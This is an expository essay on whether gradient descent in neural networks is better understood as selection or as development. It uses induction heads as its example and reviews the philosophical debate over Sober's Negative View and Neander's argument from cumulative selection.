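# Gradient descent as selection or as development: explaining the mechanisms a neural network learns

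## What is to be explained, and two ways of explaining it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The largest language models have billions or trillions of them, and nobody sets their values by hand. Engineers start from random values and run a procedure called gradient descent, which changes all the parameters a little at a time so that the network does better at some task. When training ends, the network often contains working parts that nobody designed. Biologists also study working parts that nobody designed, such as the eye and the wing, and they have two established ways of explaining them, by natural selection among an organism's ancestors and by the growth of the organism itself. Whether either is a good model for gradient descent is partly a question about machine learning and partly a question about explanation. Philosophers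 of biology have argued since 1984 about how much of an organism natural selection explains.

### A part that nobody put there

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Suppose "Mrs Dursley" has appeared earlier in a passage and "Mrs" now comes up again. Many trained models contain an induction head, a part that finds what followed the earlier "Mrs" and makes it more likely to be predicted next. The rule is [A][B] … [A] → [B], whatever A and B are. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) identify such heads by running a model on a repeated sequence of random tokens. They check whether the head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence and whether its output raises the probability of that token. Because the tokens are random, knowing which words usually follow which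 would not help a head pass this test.

The computation takes two steps, each carried out by an attention head, a component that brings information from earlier tokens to the position of the current one. In an early layer, a "previous-token head", as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls it, writes into each position a record of the token just before it. In a later layer, a second head compares the current token, "Mrs", with those records. The matching record is at the position of "Dursley", so the second head copies "Dursley" into the prediction. Researchers call such a subnetwork of connected components a circuit. The matching record is an example of a feature, a property of the input to which some direction or unit inside the network responds. Here the property is "the token before this one was Mrs". *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) places this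 record in a particular subspace of the model's running internal state.

The second head can match only what an earlier layer has written, so the standard design needs at least two layers. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a working case with two layers and one attention head in each. It stresses that an induction head is an ordinary attention head that has learned to do this during ordinary training.

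So why does a particular network have one? "Because engineers trained it" is true and says very little. Training needs a loss, a number L that measures how badly the network does on its task. For a language model it is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that in fact came next. Write θ for the whole list of parameters. At the initialisation, the starting point, θ is usually random. The gradient ∇L then gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter alone increased, and gradient descent applies the update

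θ → θ − η∇L(θ)

over and over, where η is a small positive number, the learning rate. If increasing some parameter would raise the loss at a rate of 0.5, and η is 0.01, that parameter goes down by 0.005. A parameter whose increase would lower the loss goes up. All of them move at once. For a small enough η the loss changes by roughly −η‖∇L‖², which is η times the sum of the squared rates with a minus sign in front, so it falls unless every rate is zero. In practice each step estimates the gradient from a sample of the data, which makes the descent "stochastic", and a single step may then go slightly wrong. Nothing in the rule refers to circuits.

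Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training and found that induction heads form abruptly, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of text. For large models, that is perhaps the first one or two per cent of training. In the same window, the models get much better at using context. Olsson and colleagues measure this by how much lower the loss is on the 500th token of a passage than on the 50th, and the difference grows from under 0.15 nats (their unit of loss) to about 0.4. When they removed induction heads from small attention-only models, almost all of this ability disappeared. They did not try this on their full-scale models, so the evidence there is correlational, and they acknowledge that something else, such as a general ability to chain layers together, might have caused both changes.

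Some predictions got worse. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, for example, the models got better at finishing "The Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. Training reduces the average error over a great deal of text, and the circuit lowered that average.

### Selection and ontogeny

In *The Units of Selection*, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's scheme to three conditions. Individuals in a population must differ from one another (variation), individuals of different kinds must survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness), and offspring must resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). The population evolves as long as all three hold. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) describes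 this as perhaps the most commonly cited summary of natural selection.

The conditions do not require genes, a struggle over scarce resources, or even organisms, though people associate all of these with Darwin. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use will still undergo selection if one divides faster. Lewontin cites test-tube experiments by Spiegelman and colleagues in which natural selection acted on strands of RNA copied by an enzyme. Without an inhibitor in the mixture, the ordinary strand and a resistant mutant both took one minute to double, but with it the ordinary strand took 4.1 minutes and the mutant took 2.0.

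*Evolution and Natural Selection*, a chapter of Peter Godfrey-Smith's textbook on the philosophy of biology, adds two qualifications. First, the three conditions do not quite guarantee change. If tall individuals have more offspring, but those offspring tend to be shorter than their parents, the two effects can cancel and leave the population unchanged. Second, the conditions do not require variation to be random, so selection can operate even where new variants already tend towards useful traits. This matters for gradient descent, whose changes to a network are very far from random.

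Ontogeny is the growth of one organism from its beginning to its mature form. When a tadpole turns into a frog, the same individual persists and its traits change. This doesn't require a population of frogs to outcompete a population of tadpoles.

Elliott Sober turned this difference into a distinction between two kinds of explanation in *The Nature of Selection* (1984). *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions* (Helgeson 2015) notes that he was building on Lewontin's later work. Sober's example is a classroom in which every child reads at third-grade level. Suppose first that teachers taught each of them. A developmental explanation of the room then collects the stories of how each child learned. Suppose instead that only children who already read at that level were admitted. The admission rule then explains why the room contains no weaker readers, without describing how anyone learned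 to read. A selectional explanation like this one accounts for the makeup of a group by which members got in or stayed, and takes each member's traits as given. The rule doesn't explain why Sam, one of the children, can read at that level, because he could already do so before he was admitted. Sober held that natural selection likewise doesn't explain the traits of individual organisms, a thesis that philosophers now call the Negative View.

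Suppose every network in a collection of trained networks has induction heads. This could have come about in two ways. Perhaps each network has several layers and formed the heads while training on 5 billion tokens. Or perhaps the collection once also included one-layer networks, which lacked induction heads, and an engineer removed them. The removal explains why every network left in the collection has induction heads, but not how any of them formed those heads. An ordinary training run involves a single network and no such removal, so the developmental explanation looks like the obvious one.

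Selection might also occur among the parts of a single network. A model has many attention heads from the start, and only some of them end up doing induction. Training may have developed this ability in those heads, or it may have strengthened heads whose random starting values already favored induction. This is an empirical question, and the answer could differ from one mechanism to another.

### Three questions about one trait

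Karen Neander, who published objections to Sober from 1988 onwards, thought that talk of "explaining a trait" conflated three questions. How does an individual organism develop the trait? Why did the trait persist and spread in a population once it was present? How did genes and developmental processes capable of producing it first arise? Nearly everyone agrees that selection helps answer the second question. The dispute is over the third, which Neander thought selection also helps answer, because selection is cumulative.

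A developmental explanation of the induction head would describe which parameter updates turned two attention heads with random values into a pair that works together, and in what order. Olsson and colleagues measured when these changes happened and some of their effects, but a full explanation would go through the changes step by step.

The question of persistence is why the circuit remains after billions of further tokens of training. The loss explains most of this. In the small attention-only models, induction heads account for almost all of the context-based improvement from the start of the abrupt change until the end of training, so an update that weakened them would usually increase the loss, and gradient descent moves the parameters the other way. Larger models require more care because, although the measured benefit of context stays at about 0.4 nats, Olsson and colleagues point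 out that the mechanisms could change while the score stays constant. The biological question also covers spread, which has no obvious counterpart for a single network that leaves no descendants.

The origin question is the hardest. The second head has nothing to match until the first has written its records, so to explain how the circuit began, we have to show either what use one half was before the other existed or how both could grow together from weak beginnings. Biologists face a similar problem in explaining how eyes and wings evolved.

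In biology the first and third questions have different answers because they concern different stretches of time. A frog grows its eyes in weeks, using genes whose history goes back hundreds of millions of years. A network trained from random values has only one such stretch, its training. The updates that gave this network its induction head are also how an induction head first came to exist in it. So someone explaining a network cannot, at least for a single run, explain origins by one process and acquisition by another, as a biologist can with evolution and development.

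### Rather than what?

Some disagreements about what explains a trait come from stating only half of the question. A question of the form "why this rather than that?" is contrastive, and a good answer picks out something that would have led to the named alternative had it been different. In Helgeson's example, he took the subway to work and arrived at 9:00. He arrived at 9:00 rather than 9:30 because he took the subway instead of walking. The subway hardly matters to why he arrived at work rather than staying at home; the answer to that might be that it was a Tuesday.

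The alternative must also concern the same individual. Helgeson imagines someone explaining that he arrived at 9:00 rather than 9:30 because he woke up that morning instead of dying in his sleep. Had he died, his colleague Charlotte might well have arrived at 9:30, but he would not have arrived at all. Witteveen (2019) states the general requirement in *Natural Selection and Contrastive Explanation*. Asking why an organism has one trait rather than another presupposes that the organism exists, so "it might never have been born" does not answer the question. Much of the dispute over the Negative View depends on this requirement, since a different history of selection tends to produce different organisms.

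A single network in training is an easier case. We can return to the same initialisation, train on different text, and see whether an induction head forms. Both runs start from the same existing network, much as the subway trip and the walk both start from one man leaving his house. So it makes sense to ask why this particular network has an induction head rather than lacking one.

But the answer still moves with the contrast. Why does a two-layer network have an induction head when a one-layer network never does? The reason is architectural: a single layer cannot chain two heads. Olsson and colleagues tested this by altering the design. A head finds a token by means of a vector called its key, and they let each head blend the key k of every token j with the key of the token before it,

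k_j → σ(α)k_j + (1 − σ(α))k_{j−1},

where α is one more trainable parameter and σ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. A single layer could now do what had taken two. One-layer models duly became good at using context, and deeper models got there earlier than before. The experiment explains why the ability appears in one design rather than not at all, or sooner rather than later, without any appeal to selection.

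We can also ask why these parameters form a circuit that copies the token that followed the current token's last occurrence, rather than, say, the token two places further on. The same architecture could presumably implement either circuit. The explanation has to mention that the first circuit predicts text better and that training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. It has the same form as explaining a trait by its usefulness, which biologists do by appealing to natural selection.

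It is not obvious whether training is better explained as selection or as development. Training changes a single network without eliminating rivals or producing offspring, so if the network is the individual, training does not meet Lewontin's conditions for selection. But training also differs from development, because each step of gradient descent depends on how small changes to the network would affect its loss, whereas a tadpole's legs do not grow in response to a measure of how much each small change would help it jump. The two categories also overlap within biology. Lewontin remarked that cells of different types divide at different rates in a growing body, so in the broadest sense an organism's form results from selection among its cells. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, goes further and argues that a single system with no population or reproduction can undergo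 selection, with neural networks among the examples. However, Arthur's first condition is that the system's features vary randomly over time, whereas the loss determines the direction of a gradient step.

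## Sober's argument that selection does not explain an individual's traits

Sober arrived at the Negative View while contrasting Darwin's theory with earlier ones, especially Lamarck's. Lamarck thought that a species changes because its members do, as when giraffes stretch to reach leaves, grow longer necks, and pass them on to their offspring. In Darwin's theory, the species can change even if stretching never lengthens a giraffe's neck, as long as giraffes with longer necks leave more offspring. In *The Nature of Selection*, Sober concluded that selection explains why the giraffe population consists of long-necked individuals rather than other individuals with shorter necks, but not why any one of those giraffes has a long neck.

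### The argument step by step

Take a woman, Ann, who has an opposable thumb. Sober's argument, which he gave in the book's fifth chapter and sharpened in a 1995 reply to Neander, goes roughly like this:

1. Selection changes a population by affecting which organisms survive and reproduce. It does not rewrite what any organism has inherited.
2. Suppose selection had acted differently on earlier generations. Either Ann's ancestors would still have reproduced as they did, and Ann would have inherited the same thumb, or some of them would not have, and Ann would never have existed.
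3. So a difference in selection alone would never have produced Ann without a thumb.
4. Selection explains why Ann has a thumb rather than lacking one only if, under different selection, she would have lacked one.
5. Therefore, selection does not explain why Ann has a thumb rather than lacking one.

The same reasoning is supposed to cover every inherited trait of every organism.

In *Functional Analysis* (1975), Robert Cummins had already argued that selection does not change what an organism inherits. An animal's heart grows according to a plan it inherited. If the heart pumps well, the animal is more likely to survive and leave offspring, but that success does not improve the animal's own plan. Good hearts become common because animals with plans for good hearts leave more copies of those plans. Gradient descent differs because it uses a network's performance to change that same network's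 parameters.

The philosopher Fred Dretske made a similar point with a collector called Clyde, who likes clocks that run slow. Clyde's taste explains why he owns so many slow clocks, and why he owns one called Ben, but not why Ben runs slow. Ben runs slow because of a fault in its mechanism, which would be there even if Clyde had preferred fast clocks.

Ben existed before Clyde chose it, as Sober's schoolchildren existed before anyone admitted them to the class. But natural selection affects which organisms come into existence. One might therefore argue against Sober that thumbs helped Ann's ancestors to reproduce, which helps explain why Ann exists, and that whatever explains why she exists also explains why she has a thumb.

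*The Negative View of Natural Selection* (Birch, 2012) rejects Sober's conclusion but shows that this short argument proves too much. Suppose Ann's ancestors also benefited from having an appendix. Selection for the appendix would then help explain why she exists and so, by the same reasoning, would explain her thumb. The mistake is to assume that whatever explains her existence also explains each of her traits. In Sober's own example, his sweet tooth explains why the waiter brings him a dessert, but not why the dessert is cake rather than ice cream.

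### Would it have been the same organism?

*There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions in the Debate over Selection* (Helgeson, 2015) presents the smallest case that raises the problem, with two generations of asexual organisms. Organism 1 has trait b and organism 2 has trait B. Conditions favor b, so organism 1 survives and produces organism 3, which inherits b. If conditions had favored B, organism 2 would have survived instead and produced organism 4, which would have had B.

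Selection may well explain why organism 3 exists rather than organism 4. But to explain why organism 3 has b rather than B, we must compare the actual case with one in which organism 3 itself has B. A case in which organism 4 exists instead would qualify only if organisms 3 and 4 were the same individual, and Sober took for granted that they are not.

Mohan Matthen made that assumption more obvious by changing the case to sexual reproduction, so that the two possible offspring share a parent. In the actual history, selection reduces the number of organisms with genotype BB, so a mother with genotype bb mates with another bb, and their offspring is bb. In the alternative history, selection reduces the number of bb organisms instead, so the same mother mates with a BB, and her offspring is Bb. Sober needs a reason to say that these would be two different offspring, rather than one offspring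 that might have had either genotype.

Matthen suggested that Sober must be assuming that an organism in one possible history can be the same individual as an organism in another only if both have the same parents. Joel Pust reached the same conclusion in 2001 and called the assumption origin essentialism, after an idea in Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity*. On this view, if Ann's mother had had a child with another man, that child would not have been Ann.

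The argument needs some such rule because preventing Ann's actual parents from reproducing does not by itself prevent Ann from existing. Without the rule, she might have been born to a different couple, one without thumbs. Origin essentialism rules this out. Under origin essentialism, Ann could not have had a different mother, her mother could not have had a different mother, and so on, so a change in selection that removes any of her ancestors also removes her.

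In *Discussion. Evolution, Wisconsin style*, Matthen (1999) objects that this assumption is not part of population genetics and that Sober therefore has no good reason to make it. The first claim seems right, since population genetics deals with the frequencies of genotypes and how they change. It can predict that there will be fewer BB organisms in the next generation without determining whether a particular Bb organism would have been the same individual as a particular bb one.

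But population genetics does not establish whether the two offspring are the same individual. The Positive View requires that Ann would have existed without a thumb. Giving up origin essentialism removes one reason for saying that she would not have existed, but it does not show that she would have.

Helgeson's central argument is that both sides need a theory of identity. Sober's critics had treated this need as a weakness of the Negative View alone, and Patrick Forber (2005) had even proposed doing without such a theory as a basic commitment of the Positive View. The Negative View needs only a necessary condition for being the same individual, because that is enough to rule candidates out, and origin essentialism provides one. (It is far from sufficient, since two sisters have the same parents.) To rule a candidate in, defenders of the Positive View must state a sufficient condition. Helgeson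 finds that none of the critics had worked one out, and that Matthen had at most hinted at an approach.

A natural reply is that we often talk about what would have happened to someone without any metaphysical theory, as in "If I had trained harder, I might have finished that half-marathon." Helgeson answers that such cases rely on continuity over time. We imagine a history that matches the real one until, say, a year ago, and then departs from it. The runner who finishes the race can be traced back to that point, where she is the same person who in fact trained too little.

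An evolutionary alternative has to diverge from the real history earlier, because selection needs at least one generation to act before the organism appears. The two histories are therefore already separate when the imagined thumbless woman is conceived, and she shares no part of her life with the real Ann. Something other than continuity has to make her Ann, and people's intuitions about what that could be differ a good deal.

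Witteveen thinks that even if Ann could have had other parents, the critics would still have to show that different selection could cause her to have them, not just that it is compatible with her having them. This is a fair demand, because the Positive View is a claim about what selection explains, and Ann's being born into another family by luck would not support it.

Tim Lewens (2001) imagined a trait that raises none of these difficulties. It develops normally only if a certain proportion of the surrounding population has it, and selection keeps the proportion at that level. Under different selection, the same organism could have had the same parents and genes but developed differently. Lewens did not think this counted against the Negative View, which he took to be about genotypes. Brian McLoone (2013) replied that its defenders had rarely restricted it to genotypes, so the view as they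 stated it is false.

Witteveen responds that this is really a developmental explanation in which the state of the population is one of the causes. That may be the right name for it, but selection still makes a difference to how a particular individual turns out, so the Negative View is easier to defend if limited to inherited traits.

### Explaining in two stages

Many critics link selection to the individual through an earlier generation. Past selection explains why thumbs were present in that generation, and their presence then explains, through heredity, why Ann has a thumb. They conclude that selection explains why Ann has a thumb.

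Helgeson (2020), in *Why you have one trait rather than another*, uses a runaway trolley to show how a chain of explanations can fail. You pull a lever that diverts the trolley from five workers to one, who dies, and the next day there is a funeral. Your pulling the lever explains why one worker died rather than five, and that worker's death explains why there was a funeral rather than none. But your pulling the lever does not explain why there was a funeral rather than none, because there would have been five funerals if you had left it alone.

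The problem is in the middle of the argument, which first compares the one death with five deaths and then with no deaths. Only the second comparison bears on whether there was a funeral at all. Describing both alternatives as "the lone worker survives" makes the two halves of the argument seem to fit together, but pulling the lever affects only one of the ways the worker might have survived.

According to Helgeson, the claim that "thumbs were absent from the earlier generation" involves the same mistake. Different selection could have produced an earlier generation without thumbs, but it would have done so by replacing some of Ann's ancestors with other people. For Ann to exist without a thumb, her ancestors would have to exist and lack thumbs. If origin essentialism is true, the thumbless generation that selection could have produced cannot be the one that Ann's existence requires. If it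 is false, the two-stage argument might work, but its defenders would first have to explain why the woman at the end of the alternative history is Ann.

Bence Nanay's version (2005) adds competition for limited resources. An organism's mother may have survived to reproduce only because its uncle, who lacked her useful trait, died. Nanay infers that the uncle's death helps explain why the organism has the trait. Helgeson (2013), in *What selection can and cannot explain*, replies that this does not address Sober's claim. If the uncle had lived and the mother had died, the organism would never have existed, so it could not have had the uncle's trait instead.

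### Does an explanation have to pass Sober's test?

Birch's objection differs from all of these because he grants origin essentialism. He also grants that different selection would never, by itself, have given an organism a different inherited trait, but he denies it follows that selection explains nothing about the trait.

Birch is motivated by a worry about what the Negative View leaves unexplained. We could know every step by which a chameleon grows its sticky tongue and gripping claws, and still be amazed at how well it suits its habitat when it leaves the egg, climbs a tree and catches an insect. Development explains how the chameleon got each part, but not why the parts suit the habitat. If selection can't explain this either, Birch thinks we may be left with no explanation at all. A defender of the Negative View can say that selection explains why such tongues and claws arose and spread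 among chameleons, but Birch is asking why this particular chameleon is so well suited to its habitat.

Birch therefore challenges the test in step 4, according to which a cause explains why one thing happened rather than another only if changing that cause would have brought about the other. He imagines trying to travel from London to Paris when there are leaves on the line in London and the drivers are on strike in Paris. Removing either obstacle alone would not get him to Paris. The test therefore implies that neither the leaves nor the strike explains why he is stuck in London, but surely both do.

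Birch thinks the same thing happens all the time in biology. A moth is dark because its parents carried a gene variant for dark coloring. Suppose birds ate pale moths so reliably that pale parents would have died before breeding. Then the moth would not have existed if its parents had carried the pale variant, so it is false that it would have been pale. The test therefore implies that the parents' genes have nothing to do with their offspring's color. Birch considers this absurd and concludes that the test is at fault.

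Witteveen replies that the question presupposes the moth's existence. In the alternatives where the moth exists, pale parents produce a pale moth, so the parents' genes pass the test after all. Selection still fails it, because changing selection alone does not change the moth's color in any of those alternatives.

That answer covers the moth example but not the train example. Witteveen accepts that the simple test may fail when two causes each guarantee the same result, so he asks what would happen if selection had favored pale moths and no independent cause had guaranteed a dark one. The answer does not change. If selection were strong enough to stop the dark parents from breeding, the moth would never exist, and if it were weaker, the moth would exist and be dark.

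Birch also offers a replacement for the test, taken from Michael Strevens's *Depth* (2008). To explain why one thing happened rather than another, we first describe how the actual outcome came about and the most plausible way the alternative could have. We then look for what would have had to be different for the alternative to happen. Strevens calls these differences "switching events". In his example, Rasputin's killers drowned him rather than throwing him into a volcano because there was a river nearby and no volcano.

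Birch applies this to an asexual lineage that begins with an organism of genotype AB. Mutants with Ab or aB are less fit and leave no lasting line. Three generations later, organism 6 is AB. To explain why it is AB rather than ab, Birch considers the most plausible history in which it is ab. That history contains two successive mutations in organism 6's own line of descent. Selection also differs, because under the actual conditions the first mutant would have died out before the second mutation could occur. Selection is therefore one of the switching events, along with the mutations.

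If Birch is right, selection helps explain an individual's trait whenever the alternative could be reached only through a series of unfit intermediates. Selection would then help explain why a particular insect looks like a stick rather than a leaf, or why a particular bat has fur rather than feathers. The same would be true of the chameleon, because selection tends to remove mutations that make an organism less suited to its environment.

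Witteveen objects that the mutations and the selection determine different things. The mutations determine whether organism 6 is AB or ab. The selection determines only whether organism 6 exists, which anyone who asks why it is AB already assumes. We can say that selection explains why organism 6 exists, while inheritance and the absence of mutations explain why it is AB. These are explanations of separate facts, and both are consistent with the Negative View.

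Strevens's procedure, as Birch quotes it, has no rule against counting a difference needed only to keep the individual in existence. Witteveen gets that rule from the wording of the question. Birch and Witteveen therefore disagree about whether the conditions that make an alternative possible belong in the explanation of why it did not happen. Witteveen's answer fits the question Sober asked, which takes the organism's existence as fixed, while Birch's fits better with what people usually want to know when they ask why a chameleon is so good at catching insects.

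### What the two sides still disagree about

Both sides agree about the biology of the examples, including which organisms survive and what they pass on. They also agree that selection helps explain what a population is made up of and why a given organism exists, and that inheritance, mutation and development help explain that organism's traits. The Negative View is also compatible with selection having a creative role over many generations, which Neander's argument from cumulative selection emphasizes.

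Helgeson suggests that some of the remaining disagreement may not be real. Several critics, including Neander, often ask why an organism has a trait without naming an alternative or requiring that the alternative concern the same organism. Selection could help answer that question without answering Sober's, in which case both sides would be right. Matthen and Birch do address Sober's contrast, however, so Helgeson's suggestion does not apply to them.

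For those who keep Sober's question, the dispute with Matthen is over whether a woman with different ancestors and no thumb could have been Ann. More facts about thumbs or genes would not settle this question of identity. Defenders of the Negative View face a similar question. They say that a mutation can explain why an organism has one trait rather than another, which assumes that the same organism could have existed without the mutation. Origin essentialism allows this, since the parents would be the same, but it leaves open how different the genes could have been before the offspring would have been someone else.

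## Neander's reply from cumulative selection

Neander thought that Sober had overlooked the effects of repeated selection. In single-step selection, variants appear, some survive, and the process ends, as when a school admits only children who can already read. In cumulative selection, the survivors of one round are the starting point for the next round of variation, so each round changes which variants are likely to appear later. Neander used this to connect two of the questions she had separated. Selection helps explain why a trait persisted and spread, and if that spread makes another trait more likely to arise, selection also helps explain the origin of the second trait.

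*Individualism and Evolutionary Psychology* illustrates the argument with an imaginary species whose members each have one parent and one copy of each gene. They all carry the gene sequence A2-B2-C2, which gives them trait T. Their ancestors carried A1-B1-C1. The genes mutated one at a time, and selection favored each new sequence so strongly that the whole species had it before the next mutation. We can explain why one member has T by describing how its genes produce T as it develops. Neander argued that the explanation is more complete if we add how the member inherited those genes, and she traced the inheritance back to the selection that built up the sequence.

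Suppose there are a million of these organisms in each generation, and B1 mutates to B2 in one birth in a million. If only one organism in each generation carries A2, the two mutations will occur in the same organism about once in a million generations. If every organism carries A2, this will happen about once a generation. So whatever made A2 spread also helps explain why A2 and B2 ever occurred in the same organism.

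This idea is much older than the dispute with Sober. Razeto-Barry and Frick (2011), in *Probabilistic causation and the explanatory role of natural selection*, call it the Creative View and trace it to Darwin, though they credit the geneticist Hermann Muller with the first clear account, in 1929. On the Non-creative View, mutation produces new traits and selection only preserves or eliminates them. Biology students may not hear much about the disagreement. Of eight general textbooks that Razeto-Barry and Frick checked, four had no pages on selection's creative effect, and the highest count was five.

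### The sieve and the lottery

Repeating a selection process does not make it cumulative. Sober had illustrated selection with a toy tube divided by sieves, each with smaller holes than the one above. If you put in balls of different sizes and shake the tube, only the smallest reach the bottom. The toy sorts the balls several times, but the finest sieve alone would let through the same balls, because the sieves neither shrink balls nor add new ones. Arthur gives the weathering of granite as a natural example. Feldspar and mica dissolve, leaving quartz that eventually forms a beach, but the quartz was in the rock from the start.

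Neander's example of cumulative selection is a lottery. The winning sequence has seven places, each with a number from 1 to 30, and she wants a ticket that matches it. If she throws away every losing ticket and starts again, each new ticket has one chance in 30⁷, or 21.87 billion. (A copy of her paper in circulation gives a figure equal to 30⁸, about 656 billion, which would be right for eight places. If no number could appear twice, there would be 30 × 29 × … × 24, or 10.26 billion, possible sequences.)

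Now suppose she can keep any number that is right and redraw only the others. The next draw still has one chance in 21.87 billion of completing the ticket when no numbers are right, but one chance in 30 when six are. Each number she keeps improves the odds of completing the ticket on the next draw.

Arthur works out how long such searches take. Let the target have L places, with b possible characters for each. In every round, each wrong character has a probability μ of changing, and the new character is picked at random, so it comes right with probability p = μ/b. Correct characters stay as they are. The expected number of rounds is

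- b^L for random guessing, which keeps nothing and redraws every character each time;
- L/p − (L − 1) for an ordered search, in which the places must come right in one particular order;
- about (ln L + γ)/p for an unordered search, in which they can come right in any order (γ is a constant, about 0.577).

The ordered formula is easy to understand. Each place takes about 1/p rounds, so L places take about L/p, less a little because neighboring places sometimes come right together. Arthur's main example comes from the biologist Richard Dawkins, who used the 23 letters of "METHINKSITISLIKEAWEASEL". With μ = 1, the formulas give these results:

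| Search | Seven numbers from 1 to 30 | 23 letters from an alphabet of 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 21.87 billion rounds | about 3.5 × 10³² rounds |
| Cumulative, ordered | 204 rounds | 576 rounds |
| Cumulative, unordered | about 76 rounds | about 97 rounds |

At one trial a second, random guessing would take about 10²⁵ years to find Dawkins's phrase, roughly a quadrillion times the age of the universe. The ordered search would take about ten minutes, and the unordered search about a minute and a half.

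Real evolution probably falls somewhere between the two kinds of cumulative search. Arthur compares evolution to turning HEAD into TAIL one letter at a time. If any string of letters is allowed along the way, you can replace each letter that differs. If every step has to be an English word, you need a route such as HEAD, HEAL, TEAL, TELL, TALL, TAIL, and for some pairs of words there may be no route. In biology, the equivalent of an English word is an organism that can survive and reproduce.

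The lottery also assumes that each correct number counts as progress on its own. In the imaginary species, A2 must therefore be useful before B2 and C2 exist. If it were useful only in combination with them, selection would not spread it, and the species would depend on luck for the intermediate steps. Neander's argument therefore explains the origin of a complex trait only when a series of useful steps leads to it. Biologists would have to investigate whether a particular eye or wing had such a history.

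### Cumulative selection in a population of one

Dawkins's version of the letter search breeds many copies of a phrase, but Arthur's main version has a single string that changes over time. Arthur's three conditions for cumulative selection therefore do not mention populations or reproduction:

1. The features of a system vary randomly over time.
2. Some states of the system last longer than others.
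3. The persistence of its current state is similar to that of its recent states.

The letter string meets the second condition because it improves more slowly as it approaches the target. When all 23 letters are wrong, there is a 59 per cent chance that at least one will become correct in the next round. When only one is wrong, the chance is under 4 per cent, so the string is likely to stay at 22 correct letters for some time.

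The search depends on the third condition, which Arthur calls memory. Suppose each correct letter also has a 10 per cent chance of being redrawn in each round. A string with 22 correct letters would then have only about an 11 per cent chance of keeping them all through a round. Above a certain rate of loss, which Arthur calls the error threshold, the search is effectively random.

These conditions exclude many systems. A sieve fails the first because it produces no new variation. An individual fruit fly, considered as a system whose features are its genes, also fails the first, because its genes stay the same throughout its life. Random guessing fails the third because it keeps nothing.

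Lewontin's conditions are a special case, in which the system is a population and its features are the traits of its members. Suppose a fraction x of a population of finches has long beaks, which give them a small fitness advantage s. The fraction grows at the rate sx(1 − x), so the time it takes to change by a small fixed amount is proportional to 1/(sx(1 − x)). Arthur measures persistence by this time, so differences in fitness produce differences in persistence.

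But a population that persists in this sense is not necessarily well adapted. The formula gives the same result when 1 per cent of the finches have long beaks as when 99 per cent do. To explain why the population moves towards long beaks rather than away from them, we still need to know that long beaks are an advantage. Persistence can replace reproduction in Arthur's general account, but in this example fitness determines the direction of change.

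### Many carriers and retained progress

Godfrey-Smith distinguishes two kinds of explanation that involve selection. A distribution explanation takes a set of variants as given and explains why some are common and others rare. An origin explanation explains how a population came to contain a variant in the first place. He thinks selection can contribute to an origin explanation by making an intermediate form common, so that there are more individuals in which one further mutation would produce the new trait.

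That happened when A2 spread through the million organisms, but it cannot happen to Arthur's single string, which never becomes more common. The string reaches its target only because it keeps its correct letters. Cumulative selection can therefore be creative in two ways, by multiplying the carriers of a useful step and by retaining the step so that later ones can build on it.

Having many carriers does not help much if nothing is retained. A billion random guesses would be enough to find a target of about 6 letters, and a billion individuals making a billion guesses each could expect to find one of only about 12. Twenty-six people guessing at Dawkins's phrase would cut the expected time from about 10²⁵ years to about 4 × 10²³, which is still far too long.

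Extra copies are much more useful with retention. Suppose each round of the ordered search makes 26 copies of the best string so far, redraws the wrong letters in each, and keeps the best result. The chance that at least one copy gets the next letter right is about 64 per cent, so the whole phrase takes no more than 36 rounds on average, compared with 576 for a single string. Retention makes the search possible, and the number of copies affects how long each step takes. In real populations, where useful mutations may be very rare, that number could still determine whether a trait ever evolves.

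Razeto-Barry and Frick also distinguish the spread of a trait from its maintenance, which they say Neander and others had conflated. Positive selection spreads a new variant because it is better than the old one. Purifying selection maintains an existing trait by removing new variants that are worse. They argue that only positive selection can be cumulative, since purifying selection adds nothing to a series of changes. This is true of purifying selection on its own, but in a species where mutations can also damage what has already evolved, it helps to protect the earlier steps, much as Neander protects her correct numbers by not redrawing them.

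### Does this answer Sober's question?

Sober replied to Neander in 1995 that if selection had removed any of an organism's ancestors, the organism would never have existed. Given origin essentialism, this holds whether selection acted for one generation or for a million years. Cumulative selection may have made humans far more likely to evolve thumbs, but it does not follow that Ann would have existed without thumbs under different selection.

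Neander published a rejoinder, *Explaining Complex Adaptations*, the same year. According to Helgeson, she acknowledged that Sober was asking why an organism has one trait rather than another, but her argument still concerned why it has the trait, without specifying an alternative. Because she explains an individual's trait by way of an earlier generation, Helgeson's trolley objection applies to her argument.

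Neander also thought that Sober's argument relied on seeing selection as a sieve, which can only remove things. Helgeson agrees that this is a poor picture of selection, but does not find it in Sober's reasoning. The philosopher Denis Walsh went further in 1998 and accused her of misrepresenting the debate by making the origin of traits its central question. Walsh's paper also illustrates that the two questions can be answered separately, since Razeto-Barry and Frick list it among the defenses of both the Creative View and the Negative View.

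They also report Neander's claim that if selection cannot explain the origin of traits, it cannot explain the traits of individuals either. Even if that is right, it does not follow that if selection can explain origins, it can also explain the traits of individuals. Showing that selection can explain origins would remove one reason for accepting the Negative View, but Neander would still need a further argument for the Positive View.

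Her case about origins is strong. Razeto-Barry and Frick use a probabilistic test of explanation, on which a factor A is relevant to an outcome B if

P(B | A and T) ≠ P(B | not-A and T),

where T stands for the conditions that we hold fixed. In Neander's lottery, let A be the rule of keeping correct numbers, B a complete match, and T a limit of 100 draws. With the rule, the probability of a match is about 79 per cent. Without it, the probability is about one in 219 million. Any reasonable account of why a winning ticket turned up would have to mention the rule.

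The test cannot settle Sober's question in the same way, because T would have to include whatever Ann's existence requires, and the two sides disagree about what that is. So Neander's argument shows that selection explains why there are organisms with opposable thumbs at all, which Sober can accept, but it does not show that selection explains why Ann has a thumb rather than lacking one.

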